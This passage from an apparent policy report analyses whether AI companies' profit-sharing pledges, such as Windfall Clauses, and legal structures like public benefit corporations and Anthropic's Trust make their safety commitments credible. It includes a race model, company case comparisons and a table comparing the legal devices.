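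Bova and colleagues then let both companies pledge a share τ of the prize to good causes. A company values a donated dollar less than a dollar it keeps, and the model calls the difference *donation enmity*, *d*. If *d* is 0.2, a donated dollar is worth 80 cents to the company. The loser values the donation too, so the pledge brings the payoffs of winning and losing closer together. It has the same effect on safety as lowering the companies' enmity from *e* to

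*e*(1 − τ) / (1 − *d*τ).

The other company now has less to gain by overtaking, so the leader can afford to be safer. With *d* at 0.2, the example works out as follows:

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Winner's expected payoff | Loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 9.5% | 57% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

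Both companies do better with a large pledge, even if the winner gives away most of its prize, because without the pledge the winner would probably cause a disaster and get nothing. But a pledge of 9.5 percent, the share the illustrative Windfall Clause would take from a profit of $2 trillion, has little effect. A clause that made the race much safer would have to take a far larger share than the one O'Keefe and colleagues proposed.

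Companies in the model would sign even if they valued a donated dollar at less than a dollar they kept. Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company puts itself at a disadvantage by going first. In their standard case, two companies don't yet know who is ahead, and both would pledge the entire prize if a donated dollar were worth at least about 60 cents to them. Companies are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five companies instead of two, the model's formulas put the average chance of disaster at 45 percent instead of 23 percent, and the companies would sign even if a donated dollar were worth only about 33 cents to them.

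Companies that adopt a Windfall Clause early might want to leave once they learn who is ahead, but Bova and colleagues find that they would usually still prefer the clause to having none. The leader may want a weaker clause, and it has no use for one if its lead is large enough for it to be fully safe anyway. Bova and colleagues conclude that an early clause is a credible commitment because companies have no reason to abandon it mid-race.

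That conclusion doesn't cover what happens after the race, because the model assumes that the winner pays. In the last row of the table, a company that has won safely could raise its payoff from 0.87 to 1 by keeping the money. Refusing to pay can no longer cause a disaster, so the company's original reason for signing is gone, as Kydland and Prescott's theory would predict. Bova and colleagues recognize that a winner might break its promise or become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They reply that companies have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit, but that incentive doesn't ensure that an enforceable promise is available.

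Doubts about enforcement would also make the race more dangerous. If both companies thought the winner had a 50 percent chance of escaping the 65 percent pledge, they would act as if it were a pledge of about 33 percent that was sure to be enforced. The chance of disaster would then be about 45 percent instead of zero.

The model also assumes that there is one winner, that a disaster hurts every company equally, and that windfall profits always come with a risk of disaster. If several companies can succeed at once, losing the race matters less, and so does the clause. The requirement that everyone sign may be the hardest to meet, because one company that refused, perhaps in a country whose courts wouldn't enforce the contract, would keep the clause from taking effect for everyone else.

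### What companies have done

If legal structure makes a company's claims more believable, companies with stronger structures should keep to their missions better when money is at stake. Lévesque examines this by comparing the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. Unlike the other two, Google is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI has changed its structure twice, so she can also compare its conduct under each structure.

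Lévesque finds that all three companies resolve tensions between mission and money "in favor of financial interest". In *Coming Soon*, an announcement of her report, Lévesque (2026) is more cautious, saying that corporate structure "alone" does not force companies to live up to their missions. She expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put the mission first, but says they also give activists new tools, including shareholder campaigns and securities law's stricter duties for listed companies.

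Other evidence fits her view. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their AI, then gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. Two are PBCs and two belong to ordinary corporations. The index also moved Meta, which has no special mission structure, from sixth to fourth place on safety.

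A strong legal duty didn't prevent complaints at OpenAI either. Its managers still had to put the mission ahead of profit in May 2024, when Jan Leike, a leader of its safety work, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". TIME reported that Altman acknowledged the criticism and that Leike then moved to Anthropic.

Lévesque's comparison can't establish how much legal structure affects a company's behavior. It covers only three companies, all of which need enormous amounts of capital and compete for the same customers and researchers. They may behave alike because these pressures are stronger than any legal structure, or because the structures they chose were weak. A company with a fixed payment in its charter and an outside charity able to sue might behave differently, but the sample doesn't include one. No one can observe what Anthropic would have done without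 its Trust. OpenAI's changes in legal form provide a little evidence, but its technology, investors and competitors changed at the same time.

A dispute with the Pentagon is evidence that AI companies do not all behave alike. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #166*, reported that Google had agreed to let the military use its AI for "all lawful use" and to modify or remove safety barriers on request. By his account, Google was under no deadline or pressure to do so. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demands, and the government was still treating it as a supply chain risk. Because refusing harmed the company, the decision gives outsiders more evidence about Anthropic's leaders than a promise that required no sacrifice would.

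It is harder to say whether Anthropic's legal structure influenced that decision. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that a company's structure may shape how it balances profit, safety and national security. But Anthropic's founders chose the structure, and people who care enough about a mission to create a trust may also be more willing to refuse a contract. In that case, the structure would be a sign of what the founders were like in 2023, when they created the Trust, and would give the public less assurance about whoever runs Anthropic in 2045.

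### Whether sharing profits supports claims about safety

Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, studies business designs that divide both control and cash flows so that the public interest comes before profit. A commitment to share profits changes only who gets the cash, but claims about safety mostly depend on control, because somebody has to be able to stop a release. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, asked "who actually gets to say no" when the company's commercial and safety interests collide. A health fund entitled to a tenth of the profits has no say in whether to stop a release.

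Sharing profits can still help indirectly. One reason, from the model by Bova and colleagues, is that companies take fewer risks when winning is worth less to them. But this requires a large pledge from every competitor. If one company alone pledges a tenth of its profits, it keeps nine-tenths of the reward for cutting corners, and its rivals have as much reason to race as before.

Sharing profits can also work against safety. A charity that expects $10 billion a year from an AI company may be reluctant to criticize it. The company might use its generosity to argue for lighter regulation. A legislator might reasonably accept that the company will pay for malaria nets, but that isn't evidence that its next model is safe.

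A company that wants people to believe a safety claim could instead stake money on it, as Williamson's theory suggests. Suppose it promises that outside experts will test every major model before release, and deposits $10 billion in shares that it will lose if it is caught breaking the promise. If it has a 60 percent chance of getting caught, skipping the tests has an expected penalty of $6 billion. If skipping them would earn it only $5 billion, it has a reason to run the tests. A Windfall Clause with a 20 percent rate would take at most $1 billion of that gain, and only if the company was already making more than a trillion dollars a year.

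This arrangement needs a promise specific enough to judge and someone competent and independent to decide whether the company has broken it. "We will release only safe models" would lead to endless argument, while "we will not release a model until this laboratory has tested it for 30 days" would be fairly easy to check. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery", and a profit-sharing clause doesn't provide the kind needed for safety.

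Nor would a deposit be enough for the worst risks, because a company can't deposit anything close to the harm it might cause in a disaster that could kill millions of people. Tallarita (2024), in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?*, warns policymakers that relying on AI companies to regulate themselves could be a fatal mistake. A government can inspect a company and stop a release without the company's consent.

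### How the legal devices compare

Outsiders can judge how far to rely on a company's promise to share its gains by asking what triggers a payment, whether anyone outside the company can enforce the promise, how hard it is to reverse, whether they can see its terms, and how much of the gains it covers. Doing well on one of these five tests can't make up for failing another completely. OpenAI's profit cap covered more of the extreme gains than anything else a leading AI company has tried, but its terms were secret and it lasted only six years.

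| Device | Clear trigger | Outside enforcer | Difficulty of reversal | Visibility | Coverage of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission statement on a website | None | None | Low | High | None guaranteed |
| PBC with a broad purpose | None | None, since only shareholders can sue | Low: a majority vote | Medium: public charter, but reports may be private | None guaranteed |
| Fixed payment in the charter | Strong | Strong only with a matching contract or special share | Medium to high, if the recipient has a veto | High | The stated share of profits |
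| Windfall Clause | Strong once profits arrive | Strong: the distributor can sue | Medium: early breach may be cheap | High if published | Small until profits are enormous |
| OpenAI's profit cap (2019–2025) | Strong on paper | Medium: attorneys general | Low in practice | Low | Everything above the caps |
| OpenAI's restructuring agreements | Strong for some governance rules, none for profits | Strong: two attorneys general | Medium: they could agree to loosen the terms | High | None guaranteed |
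| The OpenAI Foundation's shares | None needed to own them, but none for spending | Medium: attorneys general | High | Medium: public tax filings, but secret warrant terms | About a quarter of the company, before dilution |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Medium: trustees choose most directors | Medium: founders and employees may override it | Medium | None guaranteed |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None: the board decides | None | Low until Anthropic adopts binding rules | Medium | About 5% of the company |
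| Anthropic founders' pledges | None | None | Low: each founder can revoke | Medium | About 8% of the company |
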